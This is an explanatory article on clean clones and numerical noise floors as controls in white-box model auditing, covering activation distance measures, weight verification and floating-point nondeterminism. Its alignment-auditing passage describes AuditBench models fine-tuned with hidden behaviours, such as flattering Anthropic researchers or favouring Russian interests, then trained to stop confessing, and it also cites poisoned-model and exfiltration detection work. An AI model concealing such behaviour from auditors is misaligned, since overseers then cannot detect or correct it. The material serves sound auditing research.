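# Clean clones and numerical noise floors as controls in white-box model auditing

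## Comparing the insides of two models, and why the comparison needs a control

A white-box audit examines an AI model's weights or internal activations as well as the text it produces. Many such audits compare a suspect, the model under examination, with a reference, a model the auditor trusts and often the one the suspect was trained from. The auditor runs both models on the same prompts, records their internal activations, and uses a formula to summarize the difference as a distance.

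That distance can be above zero even when the models are identical, because computers round their arithmetic and two runs of one unchanged model can round differently. The usual remedy is a clean clone, a copy of the reference with bit-for-bit identical weights, which the auditor puts through the whole procedure as though it were a suspect. Any distance between the clone and the reference must come from the procedure. The part that comes from arithmetic alone is called the numerical floor.

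### Tokens, layers and activations

The models in question are transformers, as are nearly all current language models. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A lookup table turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), which a stack of layers then updates in turn. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process as a running sum, called the residual stream. Each layer takes a linear projection of the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Within a layer, the attention part moves information between token positions, and the feedforward part works on each position separately. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into a score for every possible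 next token.

Weights are the numbers set by training, and they stay fixed when the model runs. Activations are the temporary numbers that the weights produce from a particular prompt, and here the word usually means the residual-stream vectors. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) labels each of these vectors with its layer and token position. An auditor needs both labels to match vectors in the suspect model with those in the reference model. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller body of data, which changes the weights and therefore the activations.

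Subtracting one model's activations from another's makes sense only because of this shared ancestry. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, adjust every matrix that touches it to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. So there is no reason to expect coordinate 7 to represent the same thing in two models trained from separate random starting points. A fine-tuned model starts with the reference model's coordinates and usually keeps them, at least roughly.

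The inputs have to match too. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) makes each comparison on the same input, at the same layer and position, and separates the prompt from the text the model generates. Once two runs have generated different tokens, their inputs differ, so a large distance after that point may reflect only the difference in text.

### Four measures, and what each leaves out

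Write x for the reference's activation and y for the suspect's, at one prompt, layer and position. The length of a vector, ‖x‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Three common measures work on this single pair:

- Maximum absolute difference: the largest value of |yᵢ − xᵢ| over all coordinates i
- Relative L2 distance: ‖x − y‖ / ‖x‖
- Cosine similarity: (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) scores whole sets of activations. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for comparing networks that do not share coordinates. The auditor stacks the reference's vectors for n inputs as the rows of a matrix X, does the same for the suspect in Y, and subtracts from every column its mean. In its usual linear form,

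CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where the length of a matrix is again the root of the sum of its squared entries. In effect the formula records how similar each pair of inputs looks inside one model, does the same inside the other, and checks whether the two patterns agree. The score runs from 0 to 1.

A toy example shows how to compute all four measures. Suppose activations have two coordinates and the reference gives (3, 4), (−3, 4), (3, −4) and (−3, −4) on four prompts. The suspect matches it on the second and third prompts but gives (3, 5) on the first and (−3, −5) on the last. On the first prompt the difference is (0, 1), so the maximum absolute difference is 1. The reference vector has length 5, so the relative L2 distance is 1/5, or 0.2. The cosine is 29 / (5 × 5.83), about 0.995. CKA uses all four prompts, and the columns need no centering because they already average zero. The entries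 of YᵀX are 36, 0, 6 and 72, and their squares add up to 6,516. The two lengths in the denominator are 73.43 and 89.96, so the score is 0.986.

Comparing four other suspects with the same reference shows how the measures differ. The first three columns of numbers are for the first prompt, and the last is for all four prompts together.

| Suspect | Max. absolute difference | Relative L2 | Cosine | CKA |
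|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The suspect worked through above | 1 | 0.2 | 0.995 | 0.986 |
| Every vector doubled | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Every vector turned by 90 degrees | 7 | 1.41 | 0 | 1 |
| (10, 0) added to every vector | 10 | 2 | 0.81 | 1 |

The maximum absolute difference does not account for scale, so a gap of 1 that matters in a vector with norm 5 is treated the same as a negligible gap of 1 in a vector with norm 5,000. It also does not depend on how many coordinates changed. Relative L2 distance corrects for scale, but the largest coordinates dominate it, and it does not measure the direction of the change. Cosine similarity does not depend on the norm, and it is insensitive near 1. A perpendicular displacement of one per cent lowers it by only about 0.00005, so a cosine that prints as 1.000 is weak evidence that two vectors are equal.

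The last three suspects in the table all have a CKA of 1. Kornblith and colleagues wanted CKA to be unaffected by rotation and uniform scaling, since neither matters when the networks being compared never shared coordinates. Centring the columns also removes constant shifts. But a fine-tune and its base do share coordinates, so these changes can matter to an auditor. Rotating every vector by 90 degrees would wreck the model if the later layers had not changed to match, and CKA would still be 1.

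The score can be misleadingly high as well as misleadingly low. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) shows that standard CKA approaches its maximum even for matrices of independent random numbers if they have many more columns than rows. White-box audits can easily produce matrices of this shape. For two random matrices with N rows and P columns each, an approximation quoted in the paper reduces to P / (P + N + 1). With 50 prompts and one 4,096-coordinate vector per prompt, two unrelated sets of activations would score about 0.988, slightly more than the suspect in the worked example. A debiased version of CKA removes this effect.

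Outliers cause the opposite error. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved that the CKA between a large set of vectors and a near-identical copy can fall sharply if a single vector is moved far enough away. Experiments in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) support this. CKA fell to nearly zero as the disturbance to 2 per cent of the points grew, even though the other 98 per cent were identical.

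### Negative and positive controls

A CKA of 0.988 is evidence of close agreement only if unrelated data score much lower. Laboratory scientists often face the same problem, and they handle it by running a negative control, a test case known to lack the effect.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent out a test kit with components for three stretches of the virus's genetic material. State laboratories reported that two of the components gave a fluorescent signal even with no viral template present. The CDC's internal investigation, *Analysis of the initial lot of the CDC 2019-Novel Coronavirus (2019-nCoV) real-time RT-PCR diagnostic panel*, found a separate cause for each. Synthetic template had contaminated one component while the bulk material was in a research laboratory for quality assessment. In the other, two ingredients could pair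 up and start the reaction by themselves. The signal in virus-free samples showed that a positive result could not be trusted, but it took an investigation to find out why.

A positive control is a test case with a known effect that has been added deliberately. A test kit that stays dark on a virus-free sample may be working or broken, and trying it on a sample with known viral material shows which. *The Mask Is Not the Model* (2026) applies the same logic to a method for auditing sequence models. On one released model, the negative control read exactly 0 across 49 layers, and the method located all 16 faults that the researchers had planted. According to the paper, without the planted faults the researchers would have published false clean verdicts on three other models that had not loaded properly.

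Comparing activations can also produce false findings. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a system turns the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original's into a written description, and the researchers count how often the description mentions the word associated with that fine-tune. Some words had high hit rates. As a control, the researchers counted the same words in descriptions of the other fine-tunes. On one base model, "book" appeared in 40 per cent of these unrelated descriptions, which explains much of its apparent success.

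A clean clone is the negative control for an activation distance. It shows what the pipeline reports when the two models are the same. The pipeline is everything between the weight files and the final number, including the code that loads the model, tokenizes and batches the prompts, copies out the activations and computes the distance. An error anywhere in the pipeline, such as reading layer 15 in one model and layer 16 in the other, produces a distance that looks like a real difference between the models. The clone exposes the error, provided it is run through the suspect's code path rather than the reference's.

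*A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) reports a closely related control. The experimenters translated one model's activations and inserted them into another model, whose answers got worse. To check whether the insertion code was to blame, they used the same code to insert the receiving model's own activations. The model scored 8.84 per cent, exactly as it did with no insertion, which rules out any gross fault in the code. However, equal scores are a coarser test than equal activations, because the score represents only 35 of the 396 items, and small internal changes could easily have left those 35 answers unchanged.

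### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People reporting white-box comparisons tend to conclude from a numerical difference between two runs that the two models differ, and then that the suspect behaves harmfully. Each conclusion needs evidence beyond what supports the claim before it.

Subtracting one run from another shows whether they differ, but an auditor can attribute the difference to the models only if it is larger than what identical weights produce under the same conditions. The clone is used to measure that baseline. Even a visible change in the output may not come from a difference between the models. When Khatri changed only how many inputs the computer processed together, the first generated token changed for 2.1 per cent of inputs in one widely used 16-bit number format. An auditor who holds both sets of weights can compare the files directly, but any fine-tuning makes the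 files differ, and a mismatch in the bytes doesn't show how much the change affects the model's processing of a given prompt.

The clone cannot show whether a difference between two models is harmful. It involves no training, so it cannot show how far ordinary, harmless fine-tuning moves activations. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tested ways to find the poisoned task in 108 models fine-tuned on tampered data. Signals that compared internal states with the base model alone were worse at shortlisting that task than the paper's main method, which needs no access to internals. The internal signals put the right task in the top three for every model only when the auditor also had models fine-tuned on clean data for comparison. More generally, *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) notes that models with similar outputs may have dissimilar internals, and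 that a high similarity score on one set of inputs need not carry over to others.

Alignment auditing is the search for hidden or unintended harmful behaviour in AI systems. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models for testing auditing methods. They fine-tuned each from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an openly available model, to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally, or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Half the models learned their behaviour from sample conversations and half from documents describing it. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the models trained on conversations at first admitted to the behaviour on about 9 per cent of test prompts, and those trained on documents on about 51 per cent. They then trained the models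 not to confess, and the more effective of two methods reduced these rates to about 1 and 2 per cent respectively.

Researchers implant behaviours in models so that they can check an auditor's findings against a known answer. An auditor who finds nothing in an ordinary model cannot know whether there was nothing to find. In AuditBench, an automated investigator limited to ordinary chat identified the implanted behaviour in 35.5 per cent of its runs. With the best additional tool, which did not use the models' internals, it succeeded in 58 per cent. With a tool that steered the models' activations towards honesty, it succeeded in only 22.3 per cent, and Sheshadri and colleagues observe that the steered models often admitted to misalignment they did not have. All 56 models are in effect positive controls, so these success rates measure how often an auditor finds a behaviour that is present,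 but not how often it would wrongly report a problem in a harmless model.

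## Making a clean clone and proving that it is identical

Making a clean clone of the reference takes minutes. Proving that it still matches when the audit runs takes more care, because a model changes form several times between the download and the first activation, and two models that match in one form can differ in the next.

### From the file to the running model

The quickest way to compare two weight files is to hash them. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number called a digest. Changing one bit of the file produces an unrelated digest. In practice, no two different files have the same digest, so weight files with equal digests are identical in every byte.

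Unequal digests do not prove that the weights differ, because a weight file contains more than weights. Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression* that safetensors is one of two formats that together account for over 90 per cent of the storage on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. According to the format's description on docs.rs, a safetensors file begins with a header that lists the name, number format, shape and position of each tensor (an array of numbers, such as a weight matrix), followed by the raw numbers. The header may also contain padding spaces and free-text notes. The notes do not affect loading, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation*. Adding a note therefore changes the digest without changing any weight.

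Splitting the files differently has the same effect. Large models come in several files, called shards, with an index that lists which shard holds each tensor. The sample index in Hugging Face's *Loading models* covers 29 gigabytes of weights in six shards. Version 5 of the company's Transformers library, which many researchers use to load and save models, raised the default maximum shard size from 5 to 50 gigabytes, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers v5 release notes* (2026). Saving the same model again under the new default would produce a single file whose digest would match none of the six old ones.

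Researchers also change files on purpose. Before releasing the models in *PDE-OBS* (2026), a benchmark for models of physical equations, the researchers removed leftover training data structures and identifying information. This changed the digests but not the parameters, so the researchers published a list pairing each original digest with the new one.

Wang and colleagues measured how much duplication file hashes miss. In 1,742 randomly chosen repositories, removing duplicate files saved 3.8 per cent of the storage, while removing duplicate tensors saved 11.1 per cent. File hashes miss shared tensors because one changed byte gives a file a new hash, which hides everything the file still shares with its earlier versions (*TensorDex*, 2026).

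An auditor can compare the stored tensors themselves by going through them in alphabetical order and hashing each one's name, shape, number format and raw bytes. The result doesn't depend on how the tensors are divided into files. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a training system that relies on the same idea. It identifies each tensor by a stable name, full shape, number format, role and element order, so engineers can spread a model over a different number of processors and still identify every tensor.

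Identical weight files can load as different numbers in memory, because the loading program chooses the number format. Since version 5, Transformers has by default used the format given in a settings file called config.json. Earlier versions defaulted to a 32-bit format. The user can override either default. Two auditors with the same weight file but different library versions could therefore have different models in memory.

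The effect of converting weights between formats depends on the direction. Most large language models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format. Converting bfloat16 weights to 32 bits preserves every value, but later arithmetic rounds more finely, so the activations differ. Converting 32-bit weights to bfloat16 rounds the weights themselves. Just above 1, neighbouring bfloat16 values are 1/128 apart, so 1.001 becomes 1. Another format, float16, has finer steps than bfloat16 but a narrower range, so converting from bfloat16 turns 2⁻³⁰ into 0 and 2¹⁷ into infinity.

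A program can also load the wrong weights. *Checkpoint Reload Explains Most of the Measured State Gap* (2026) describes a training program that saved a table of a model's states using the weights from the end of training, then automatically reloaded the weights that had scored best. The states in the table differed greatly from those produced by the reloaded weights. Using the matching weights removed 91 per cent of this gap in one run and 90 per cent in the other.

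Two models with identical tensors in memory can still produce different activations, because a running model also depends on its settings file and chat template. The settings file contains numbers that are not stored in the weights, such as a constant that governs how the model encodes token positions, and changing that constant changes the activations. The chat template wraps the user's message in markers showing who is speaking, so a different template can turn the same prompt into a different sequence of tokens.

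A different tokenizer can do this too, but file hashes are also a poor test for tokenizers. *Delta Tokenizer* (2026) lists 146 public repositories whose tokenizer file is an exact copy of one of eleven reference files. Another 48 have files that differ in their bytes but describe the same tokenizer as one of the eleven. Comparing the token IDs that both systems produce for the audit's prompts avoids this problem and also tests the template.

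Some repositories also supply their own code for running the model, and Hugging Face advises users to pin that code to one commit, which identifies an exact version of the repository. The code relies on kernels, the small routines that carry out arithmetic on a processor. A new library version or a different type of processor can change which kernels run, and different kernels may round differently.

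### Comparing bits instead of values

Software for comparing tensors usually tests whether their values are equal, which is too lenient in some cases and too strict in others.

| Pair | Equality test | Bit comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and −0 | Equal | Different |
| 1 as an integer and 1 as a 32-bit floating-point number | Equal | Different |
| A not-a-number value and an exact copy of it | Different | Equal |

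Floating-point formats store the sign in a separate bit, so zero has two bit patterns. In bfloat16, positive zero is sixteen 0s, and negative zero is a 1 followed by fifteen 0s. Under floating-point rules, the two are equal. A not-a-number (NaN) value, the result of an undefined operation such as 0/0, is unequal to everything, including itself. A model with one NaN in its weights would therefore fail an equality test against a perfect copy.

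The documentation of PyTorch's *torch.equal*, a common equality test, confirms the last two rows of the table. The function ignores number formats, so bfloat16 weights can pass as equal to a 32-bit copy of themselves. This difference in format is one of the loading errors an auditor most needs to catch.

A bit comparison avoids both problems. The auditor checks that two tensors have the same shape and number format, reads the memory of each as integers of the same width, and compares the integers. A stray negative zero will rarely affect an activation, but it shows that some code has rewritten the weights, and the auditor can then find out which code did so.

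Similarity scores are no substitute. Wang and colleagues define a bit distance between two models with n weights each,

D = (1/n) Σ H(wᵢ, ŵᵢ),

where H counts the bits that differ between the i-th weight of one model and the i-th weight of the other. They use a threshold of 4 to decide whether two models belong to the same family, which gives the right answer 93.5 per cent of the time. A clone has to score exactly 0, and averaging makes that hard to see. One flipped bit in a model with 8 billion weights gives a distance of about 0.0000000001, which most programs would display as zero. The total number of differing bits is the safer figure to report.

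Cosine similarity is as insensitive near 1 for weights as it is for activations. In *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, Li (2026) tried to repeat the training of some Pythia models. Pythia is a family of language models that the research group EleutherAI released with checkpoints, copies of the weights saved at many points during training. After eight steps of training the smallest model Li used, the cosine similarity between Li's weights and the published ones was 1.000000, but the L2 distance was 0.06, so the weights were not the same.

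### A verification procedure

The following order starts with the cheapest checks and finishes with the model that will actually run.

1. Record the full commit identifier of the reference's repository and download that exact version.
2. Hash every weight file and compare the digests with those from the publisher.
3. Make the clone. If its files should differ from the reference's, compare the two sets of stored tensors by name, shape, number format and bytes.
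4. Load both models with the number format stated explicitly, then compare the tensors in memory bit by bit.
5. Compare the settings files and the token numbers for every audit prompt, and record the code, library versions and hardware.
6. Run the clone through the suspect's code path, then repeat the comparison in memory to make sure that nothing altered the weights during the run.

The commit identifier matters because version names can be misleading. The documentation of one Pythia model describes the version called "main" as identical to the final checkpoint. The community site Pythia Paths found that the two versions' weight files have matching digests in an older file format but different digests in safetensors. The name alone therefore does not prove that the weights are the same, though they may well be.

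The in-memory check should compare the loaded clone with the loaded reference. Version 5 of Transformers can merge, split or reshape tensors as it loads them, for instance by joining three attention matrices into one, so a tensor in memory may have no direct counterpart in the file.

Some research teams already automate the file checks. In *ASCENT* (2026), a study of how language models handle long texts, every program hashes the weight files again before loading them, which means reading about 16 gigabytes for the largest models, and stops if a digest has changed. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a model trained across many separately operated computers. Each computer that generated text for the training rebuilt the weights from shards, hashed them, and discarded them if the digest was wrong. Hashing after the rebuild catches reassembly mistakes as well as damaged downloads. Neither check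 detects changes made when a program converts the weights while loading them, so the comparison in step 4 is still necessary.

### Three ways to make a clone

A clone tests only the code it passes through. The best choice therefore depends on how the suspect was made.

| Clone | What should match the reference | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Second load of the same file | Files, stored tensors and loaded tensors | Loading, tokenizing, recording activations and computing the distance |
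| Re-saved copy | Stored and loaded tensors | All of that, plus saving, conversion and reading a separate set of files |
| Copy with an untrained adapter | The underlying model's tensors | Loading and running the adapter, including changes of number format |

Loading the same file a second time takes the least effort, so it makes sense to test that clone first. If it already shows an unexpected distance from the reference, the other clones will be hard to interpret. Both models depend on one file, so if the download is damaged, both have the same damage and the comparison cannot reveal it.

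To make a re-saved copy, the auditor loads the reference and saves it to a new folder. This is closer to the history of a fully fine-tuned suspect, which somebody loaded, trained and saved. The conversions in version 5 of Transformers are designed to be reversible, so saving should restore the original tensors, and the auditor can check this by comparing the stored tensors. An auditor who loads and saves a bfloat16 model in 32 bits gets a copy with the same values stored as different bit patterns, and the pipeline may then run it at the higher precision. Version 5 also combines several tokenizer files into fewer when it saves, so a difference between those files is not a problem if the token numbers agree.

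The auditor should record the source's digest during conversion, because linking the converted file to its source can be difficult later. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) compared a 16-bit model with a version compressed to four bits per weight. The researchers had a hash of the compressed file but could not verify that the file came from the same revision as the 16-bit model. They concluded that they could not attribute the differences they saw to compression alone.

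Many suspects are not complete models. Of the 1,742 repositories that Wang and colleagues sampled, 388 held small adapters, add-ons that work only with a base model. The usual kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which leaves a weight matrix W₀ as it is and trains two thin matrices, A and B, beside it. *Rethinking Adapter Placement* (2026) sets out the arithmetic. The model behaves as though its weight matrix were

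W = W₀ + (α/r) BA,

where r is the number of rows in A and columns in B, and α is a scaling constant. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and r = 16, the adapter has about 131,000 weights beside the original 16.8 million.

Training normally starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. As *Function-Space Learning Rates* (2025) explains, this makes the product BA zero, so the adapter initially changes nothing. An auditor can keep this untrained adapter as a clone. The program must still load both matrices, multiply each activation by A and then by B, scale the result and add it to the output of W₀. If the program attaches the adapter to the wrong model, the clone will reveal it.

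The clone can also expose errors in handling number formats. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) kept the adapter in 32 bits and the underlying Qwen2.5 model in bfloat16. With this mix, a program that fails to convert the sum back to 16 bits would run later operations at a different precision, and the clone's activations would drift from the reference's even though BA is zero. Even when the program works correctly, a bit comparison of activations may find a harmless sign change, because adding 0 to −0 gives 0. The distance between the activations is still zero in that case.

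The untrained adapter cannot test whether the program handles a trained one correctly. If the program silently ignored the adapter or scaled it by the wrong α, the clone would give the same result, because the untrained adapter adds zero at any scale.

### When two models should differ and do not

Hashes are just as useful for checking that the suspect differs from the reference, as it should. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) studied six Pythia models at eight checkpoints each to find out when information readable in a model's activations begins to influence its answers. Before any checkpoint entered the study, a program hashed its weights, and no two checkpoints of the same model were allowed to share a hash.

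The model with 2.8 billion parameters failed the check because files labelled as different stages of its training contained identical weights. Xun set those files aside, switched to a version that passed, and replaced the affected file records before collecting any of the study's main results. Checking file sizes or confirming that the files loaded would not have caught the problem.

EleutherAI had published five generations of the model, each in a standard version and one trained on deduplicated data. Li found that the standard version was corrupt in the latest three. In the newest generation, the standard version's single-file copies held the same weights at every checkpoint. Those weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the deduplicated model's final weights, compared with about 0.45 between the intact standard and deduplicated models of an earlier generation. The sharded copies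 at each checkpoint were instead identical to the deduplicated model's weights from the same checkpoint. Which wrong model a researcher got therefore depended on which files the program loaded. Li reported that EleutherAI was fixing the files.

If a researcher had used the single-file copies to measure how far activations move between step 1,000 and step 143,000, the distance would have been zero, apart from any numerical noise. That would have suggested that 142,000 steps of training had left the model's internals unchanged. Comparing the sharded copies of the standard and deduplicated models would have suggested that removing duplicates from the training data has no effect. In both cases, the researcher would have been comparing a model with itself. In an audit, the same mistake could lead auditors to clear a suspect model they had never examined.

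Comparing a download with its published digest would not have helped. Hugging Face's *Adding safetensors variant of this model* lists a SHA-256 digest for a weight file in this repository, but a matching digest shows only that the download is identical to the uploaded file, not that the file contains the right weights. Xun's rule detects the repeated weights in the single-file copies, but by itself it would miss the fault in the sharded ones, because their weights do change from step to step. Finding that fault requires comparing weights across models as well as across checkpoints. An auditor should hash the tensors of every model involved and investigate any match except the deliberate one between the reference and its clone.

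Other Pythia files have had problems too. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) reports a defective checkpoint at step 116,000 of the 1-billion-parameter model. Pythia Paths notes that until February 2026 the repositories for the standard 14-million and 31-million-parameter models held models trained on deduplicated data. A search for duplicate hashes would reveal that kind of mislabelling only if the correctly labelled model were available for comparison.

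### What identity proves

If the weights match bit for bit and the rest of the system also matches, the clone and the reference implement the same mathematical function. The match does not show what that function does.

"Clean" therefore means only that the clone is as trustworthy as its reference. If somebody has tampered with the reference, the clone contains the same tampering and the distance between them is still zero. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (2026) points out that an audit of weights is only as strong as the evidence for its reference, and recommends using a digest signed by the model's publisher. An unsigned digest on the download page is weaker evidence, because anyone who can replace the file there may also be able to replace the digest.

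Even an authentic file may not be what its publisher believes it is. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) left the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia models out of its results because of a possible mismatch between the checkpoints and the order of the training data. Li later tested whether the deduplicated model had been trained on deduplicated data. In every experiment, retraining on the standard data came closer to the published weights, which Li considers convincing but not conclusive evidence of a mix-up. A clone of that model could pass every check above and still be labelled with the wrong training history.

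Identical weights also don't guarantee identical behaviour on every machine. *Weight2Shell* (2026), from the security company CertiK, found that models with matching weight-file digests behaved differently on different hardware.

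## Why identical models can give different activations

The rounding differences between a reference and its clean clone come from doing the arithmetic in a different order. Computers round after almost every operation, so changing the order can change the result. The software that runs a language model changes the order to suit the workload.

### How computers store and round numbers

A floating-point number consists of a sign bit s, an exponent e and a string of mantissa bits m. Together they represent

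(−1)ˢ × 1.m × 2ᵉ.

The exponent sets the scale, and the mantissa supplies the binary digits after the leading 1. With k mantissa bits, neighbouring values between 2ᵉ and 2ᵉ⁺¹ are 2ᵉ⁻ᵏ apart, so the gaps double at every power of two. Rounding to the nearest value moves a number by at most half a gap, which is at most one part in 2ᵏ⁺¹ of the number itself. This limit is called the unit roundoff.

| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Unit roundoff | Largest value |
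|---|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 8 | 23 | 2⁻²⁴, about 0.00000006 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| float16 | 5 | 10 | 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005 | 65,504 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 7 | 2⁻⁸, about 0.004 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |

Bfloat16 covers roughly the same range as float32 but rounds 65,536 times as coarsely. Float16 has a narrower range, which some models overflow. When Khatri ran Google's Gemma-3-4B in float16, 80 per cent of the stored tensors came out as NaN.

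Between 256 and 512, neighbouring bfloat16 values are 2 apart: 256, 258, 260 and so on. The number 257 lies exactly halfway between two of them, and the usual rule for ties picks the one whose last mantissa bit is 0, which is 256. Therefore

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256, but

256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258.

Floating-point addition, unlike ordinary addition, is not associative, so the way numbers are grouped can change their sum. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in bfloat16. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first and then 1 gives 1.0078, while adding 0.0016 and 1 first and then 0.0027 gives 1. In float32, both orders give the same result.

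Matrix multiplications in real models rarely round this often. Graphics processors (GPUs) usually multiply 16-bit numbers, keep the running total in float32, and round to 16 bits once at the end. Since float32 can represent 257 exactly, the first example would then give 258 in either order.

The float32 totals can still differ in their last few bits, but this affects the 16-bit result only if a rounding boundary lies between them. Suppose two totals just above 1 differ by 2⁻²⁰. The boundaries there are 2⁻⁷ apart, so only about one such pair in 8,000 would round to different values, which would differ by one bfloat16 step, 1/128. After a single multiplication, a few coordinates therefore tend to differ noticeably while the rest match exactly.

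### From the batch to the activation

A server usually processes several prompts together, as a batch. The open-source programs vLLM and SGLang, which are widely used to run language models, add requests to the batch as they arrive and remove them as they finish, so the batch size can change from one token to the next. For each batch, the software selects a kernel and divides the work among the GPU's processors. This division determines the order in which numbers are added.

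Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, illustrate the mechanism with two processors summing a row of four numbers. If the row is alone in the batch, each processor adds two of the numbers, and the kernel then combines the two partial sums. If the batch has four rows, each processor sums whole rows, one number at a time. With the row 256, 1, 1, 1 in bfloat16, the first method gives 256 + 2 = 258 and the second gives 256, while the exact sum is 259.

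Large terms that nearly cancel make the discrepancy much worse, because the rounding error depends on the size of the terms, not the size of their total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) demonstrates this with two matrices of numbers between −1,000 and 1,000. Multiplying one row of the first matrix by the second gave results that differed by up to 1,669 depending on whether the row was processed alone or in a 2,048-row batch. The example is artificial because products of around a million largely cancel, but both calculations are valid.

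Sums of this kind occur throughout a transformer. Most layers first normalize the residual-stream vector, often with RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the square root of the mean of its squared entries. Each processor can handle a token's whole vector when the batch is large, but this would leave some processors idle in a small batch, so a fast kernel may split each vector among several processors.

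Each entry of a matrix product is also a sum. The kernel normally divides the output into tiles and assigns each tile to one processor, which completes every sum in it. A 1,024 by 1,024 output has only 64 tiles of 128 by 128, but each GPU used in *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) has 114 processors. To use the idle processors, the software may divide each sum among several of them, which changes the order of addition. This method is called split-K. Very small batches may also use different hardware instructions, which can add in another order.

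Attention involves a sum over the earlier tokens in the text. When a model generates one token at a time for a few users, splitting that sum is often the only way to keep the GPU busy. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a widely used attention kernel chooses both the number of splits and the tile width based on the batch.

It is hard to tell from the source code which of these choices matter. Xin and colleagues found that 31 of 32 log-probabilities (the logarithms of the model's token probabilities) differed between two tile widths on one model. Yet 18 configurations of another kernel gave bit-for-bit identical results.

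### Caches, several GPUs and experts

Attention outputs can also depend on how much of the prompt the server has already cached. The cache stores keys and values, the vectors that attention computes for each token. Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of a kernel that works in blocks of 32 tokens, when 80 of a prompt's 128 tokens are already cached. If the kernel processes cached and new tokens separately, it needs three blocks for the first 80 tokens and two for the other 48. Without a cache, it would need only four blocks, so the terms of the sum would be grouped differently.

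Even on an otherwise idle server, two consecutive runs of the same model on the same prompt can give different activations, although the batch size is 1 in both. This can happen because the server computes everything the first time the prompt arrives but may reuse part of that work the second time.

Long prompts cause a similar problem because servers process them in chunks. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the example of two 6,000-token prompts and a chunk limit of 8,192 tokens. The first chunk holds all of the first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second, so where the server cuts the second prompt depends on the length of the first. SGLang's deterministic mode instead cuts prompts only at multiples of a fixed length.

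Large models are often split across several GPUs. Under tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of every large weight matrix and computes part of each sum, and an all-reduce operation adds the parts. In the common ring version of all-reduce, the order of addition depends on a number's position in the data, and the software may switch to another version for larger batches. Two GPUs produce only two parts, which can be added in only one way. LMSYS found one- and two-GPU set-ups deterministic at a time when larger ones still needed modified kernels. Moving from two GPUs to four regroups the sums even if both set-ups are deterministic.

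In mixture-of-experts models, a rounding error can also cause a sudden and far larger change in activations. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a small network called a router scores a set of feedforward blocks, the experts, and sends each token to the few with the highest scores. If two experts are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one processes the token, so different weights produce the activation. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, include this routing among the sources of numerical noise, though they consider batch size the most common.

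The residual stream carries the difference into later layers, whatever its source. Those layers may amplify or shrink it, so its size has to be measured.

### Repeating a run and changing the batch

Two properties help to show which runs should match. A kernel is batch-invariant if a token's result stays the same whatever the size and contents of the batch. Zhao and colleagues write this as

Fₙ(X)ᵢ = Fₘ(X′)ⱼ whenever xᵢ = x′ⱼ,

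where Fₙ is the kernel running on a batch X of n inputs, and i and j are positions in the two batches. A kernel is position-invariant if a token can move within a batch of fixed shape without changing its result. The second property is weaker and much more common.

| Operation | Batch-invariant | Position-invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RMSNorm | No | Yes |
| Standard matrix multiplication | No | Yes |
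| Attention with a variable number of splits | No | No |
| Attention without splits | Yes | Yes |
| Ring all-reduce | No | No |
| All-reduce with a fixed tree | Yes | Yes |

The table combines the classifications by Zhao and colleagues and by Gond and colleagues, which agree where they overlap. One exception is a matrix method called stream-k. Thinking Machines Lab points out that it splits the sums differently for different tiles, so it is not position-invariant.

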